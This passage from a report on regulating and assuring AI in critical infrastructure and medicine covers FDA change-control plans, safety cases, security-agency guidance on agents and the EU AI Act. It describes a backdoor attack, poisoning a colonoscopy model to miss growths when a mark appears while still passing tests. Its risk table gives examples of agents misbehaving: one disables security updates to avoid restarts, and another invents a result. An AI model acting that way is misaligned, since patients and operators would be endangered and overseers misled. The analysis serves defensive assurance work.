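UN Regulation No. 156 governs vehicle software updates in the European Union, Japan and many other countries, though not in the United States. Manufacturers must manage updates systematically and assess whether each one affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, they must go back to the authorities. This assessment is easy for a new braking threshold but much harder for a retrained vision network, because retraining may slightly change every output.

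### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A model that improves with new data might need an application for every retraining. In 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve plans for some changes in advance. The FDA issued its final guidance on these "predetermined change control plans" for AI in December 2024.

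Suppose a company sells a tool that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. Its plan would have three parts:

- **The planned changes.** The company will retrain the model twice a year on images from more hospitals, for the same medical use.
- **The protocol.** Each new version must find at least 95 per cent of the growths in 1,000 stored images, with no more false alarms than the old one.
- **The impact assessment.** Retraining might make the tool worse with one brand of endoscope, so the company will also report results for each brand.

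Under the plan, the company can release a new version without another application only if it passes. Using the model to examine a different organ would need a new application.

This approach suits trained models better than a rule that treats every update as a new product, but testing average accuracy is a weak defence against data poisoning. If the old version finds 970 of the 1,000 growths, a new one can miss another 20 and still pass. An attacker could train the model to miss growths whenever a certain mark appears in the image, and it would still pass if 20 or fewer of the stored images contain the mark. The company therefore has to protect its new training data as well as test the updated model.

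A water utility and its regulator could agree in the same way that the utility may install any retrained pump model that passes the check on every rounded combination of readings, and that any change to the monitor, sensors or limits needs a new review. This would be stronger than the colonoscopy agreement because the pump check covers every possible input within the chosen rounding.

Some clinical advisory programs are exempt from this review because US law doesn't treat them as medical devices if doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption doesn't cover programs that analyse medical images, so the colonoscopy tool wouldn't qualify. The safety of programs that do qualify depends on doctors noticing wrong advice, and the trials with deliberate errors suggest that they often don't, even after training.

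### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Most standards prescribe what engineers must do, but with a safety case the operator chooses the evidence and has to explain why it is enough. A reviewer looks for weaknesses. The US standard UL 4600 applies this approach to self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products.

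The utility's case for the pump might run like this:

1. **Claim.** The tank will overflow by accident less than once in 1,000 years.
2. **Argument.** An overflow requires the model to overfill the tank, and the monitor and the float switch to fail on the same night.
3. **Evidence.** Logs show that the model tries to overfill the tank once in 100 nights. Test records show that the monitor and the switch each fail once in 1,000 times, and a study puts the share of failures with a common cause at 10 per cent.
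4. **Assumptions.** The pump raises the water by no more than 1 cm a minute, and nobody is attacking the plant.

These figures give one overflow in about 2,700 years, so they support the claim. If the engineers retrain the model, the evidence on the monitor and the switch still holds, but the logs no longer apply. If the new model tries to overfill the tank once in 30 nights, the tank would overflow about once in 800 years, and the claim would be false. A stronger pump would make the first assumption false, and the engineers would have to recalculate the monitor's limit.

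Researchers have proposed "dynamic" safety cases, in which software checks such figures against operating data. At the pump, the software could alert the engineers if the model tried to overfill the tank more often than once in 37 nights, because the claim would then no longer be true.

A safety argument can also be about the model itself. Researchers wrote one for an earlier Safety Net, using a standard notation for such arguments. In that argument, according to Christensen and colleagues, the table counts as the formal specification, so exact agreement with it amounts to a complete test against the requirements.

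A poor safety case can be worse than none because it makes people stop looking for dangers. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They made this mistake about conventional systems that engineers could inspect. An operator with two years of pump records showing no incidents could make the same mistake about an AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

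A reviewer should therefore ask what observation would prove each claim wrong, and who is looking for it. If outsiders may attack the system, the reviewer also needs a separate argument that accounts for deliberate attacks.

### What the security agencies advise

In their December 2025 guidance on operational technology, which covers many industries, CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information.

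The sentence gives language models as an example but doesn't specify which other AI it covers. A small pump model can't make up a citation as a language model can, and the same guidance lists local controllers that use trained models to hold a known safe state. A reasonable reading is that a language model shouldn't decide when to shut a plant down, but a small predictive model may contribute if people and independent protection stay in place.

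CISA also tells operators to check first whether an established technology meets their needs. If they still want AI, they should use contracts to obtain what regulation doesn't yet guarantee. A supplier should state which AI features a product contains and where the models run, warn customers if it learns that the AI can give improper advice, and let them switch AI features off. For the pump, the utility would also learn through such a contract when a routine update to the PLC's software had added a learned function.

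In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who again included CISA, published their advice on agents. They divide the risks into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs | The procurement agent can change contracts as well as approve purchases |
| Design and configuration | Insecure choices in how people set the system up | The system checks permissions only at the start |
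| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways that nobody intended | An agent told to keep a server running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Faults spread through connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result, and the next accepts it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why something happened | Several agents share in approving a payment, and their separate logs don't show which one made the mistake |

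The agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They want organisations to give agents limited access at first, widen it as evaluations justify it, and reduce it after failures.

This limit is hard to reconcile with the document's approval rules for high-stakes actions, since AI agents would never take such actions if everyone obeyed the limit. Those rules are probably meant for organisations that go further than the agencies advise. An operator should read them as a way to reduce the harm from going further, not as permission to do so.

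Both documents are advisory and set no thresholds, such as a maximum success rate for prompt injection, so two utilities could both claim to follow the advice yet have very different protection. CISA also points out that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of this advice into law. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management or operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier of such a system must:

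- manage its risks throughout its life and use suitable data
- keep technical documentation and design the system to record events automatically
- give operators usable instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it
- achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, and protect it against attacks that include data poisoning and adversarial inputs

Operators must also follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. If a serious incident irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the supplier has to report it within two days of learning about it.

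The supplier of an AI system for critical infrastructure assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to check the result before the system goes on sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the system keeps learning in service, changes that the supplier planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's approach.

It is unclear whether the Act would cover the pump model. Its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitoring. The pump model is necessary because it runs the pump. But the Act's general definition also includes any component whose failure endangers health or property. A utility would be wise to settle this with its regulator before buying the model.

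These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for safety components of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act leaves most requirements for aircraft and road vehicles to the laws for those industries.

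The Act also treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide eligibility for essential benefits. Before using it, an authority must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and a person harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role. Older laws already apply in the meantime. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects, and administrative courts can strike down decisions that have no legal basis, as happened with Robodebt.

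The Act's human oversight rule mentions automation bias but requires only that supervisors be able to remain aware of it. An authority could comply without measuring how many wrong recommendations its staff catch.

### Are the existing rules enough?

Some engineers think that operators already have the rules they need. The zones of IEC 62443 limit what an AI component can reach, and an independent shutdown works the same way whether a bad command comes from a neural network, a programmer's mistake or a tired operator. If engineers have already assumed that the controller can fail in the worst possible way, replacing it with a trained model makes little difference.

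Recent incidents support this view. Narrower access keys and delayed deletion would have protected PocketOS, and gradual updates would have limited the CrowdStrike outage. These are long-established measures that don't require knowing how a model works. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises organisations to treat AI security as part of ordinary cyber security because "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". Existing rules are already in force and have trained inspectors, while TS 22440 and AS6983 aren't finished. A separate AI regime could also draw a small utility's only security engineer away from protecting its passwords and remote-access links, which are still easier for attackers to exploit.

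The argument against containment is that planted sentences and forged readings can arrive along permitted routes without breaking any zone rule. Containment also fails for tasks that have no clear boundary to enforce, such as giving medical advice or deciding on benefits.

Conventional checks can also create false confidence, because an operator can meet every rule on code coverage and program integrity and still not know whether a model is badly trained or poisoned. The Australian Signals Directorate advises using existing frameworks, but it calls the relevant standards immature and warns that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably.

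Much of the disagreement is about whether the operator's safety argument depends on the model being right. The operator can test this by assuming that the model gives the worst output its permissions allow and working out the consequences. If those consequences are tolerable, existing rules are largely sufficient, because all the evidence concerns conventional protection. If they aren't, the operator is relying on the model itself and needs evidence about the model's data, training and behaviour under attack.

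Existing controls protect the pump better against overflows than against an interrupted water supply. The safety argument for overflows rests on the float switch and the monitor, both of which IEC 61508 covers, but a forged well reading can still keep the pump off. An agent that only fills in payment fields can also rely on existing controls, provided the software behind it checks each value. Existing controls are not enough for an agent that answers patients unsupervised, because a wrong answer takes effect as soon as somebody believes it.

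The argument for existing rules is strongest where engineers can contain the component, so operators should exhaust containment before trying other options. But existing rules are enough only if operators apply them. Many plants connected their equipment long before IEC 62443 existed, and adding a learned component to a network without proper security zones makes an old weakness more dangerous.

### Matching the evidence to the substitution

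When a model takes over a human decision, the assurance regime for the person it replaces is of limited help. Doctors and pilots earn their licences through exams and supervised practice, and an examiner can assume that someone who handles difficult cases will also manage easy ones. A model may pass the same exam and then fail on a case that no qualified person would get wrong. The organisation should therefore test the model on the work itself, alongside the staff it would replace, and include the kinds of requests that those staff have questioned or delayed.

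The table brings these regimes together for four common substitutions:

| Substitution | Evidence needed before relying on it | Regime that fits | When the model changes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advisory model**, such as a leak forecast | Accuracy on local data; how many planted errors staff catch; proof that the protection works without the model | TR 5469, level C or D; medical device rules for clinical tools that aren't exempt | Measure accuracy again, and whether staff still catch errors | No minimum for how many errors a supervisor must catch |
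| **Bounded controller**, such as the pump model | A verified monitor and fallback; how often the model makes them act; a check of every input where possible | IEC 61508 for the protection and TR 5469 for the model; AS6983 in aviation; a safety case to connect them | Repeat the input check and update the safety case; evidence for an unchanged monitor still counts | TS 22440 and AS6983 are unfinished; failure rates don't cover attacks |
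| **Language-model agent**, such as the procurement agent | Proof that conventional software blocks intolerable actions; attack tests with retries on the real task | Existing security rules for access and zones, plus the May 2026 guidance; low-risk tasks only | Repeat the attack tests after every change of model, tools or permissions | No agreed pass mark; a supplier may change the model without notice |
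| **Replaced human decision**, such as a benefits claim | A legal basis; a trial against current staff on the same cases; regular checks of decisions nobody appealed; a working appeal to a person | Administrative and data protection law now; the EU AI Act from December 2027 | Repeat the trial, and review past decisions if it reveals an old error | No standard method for finding the checks that staff made without written rules |
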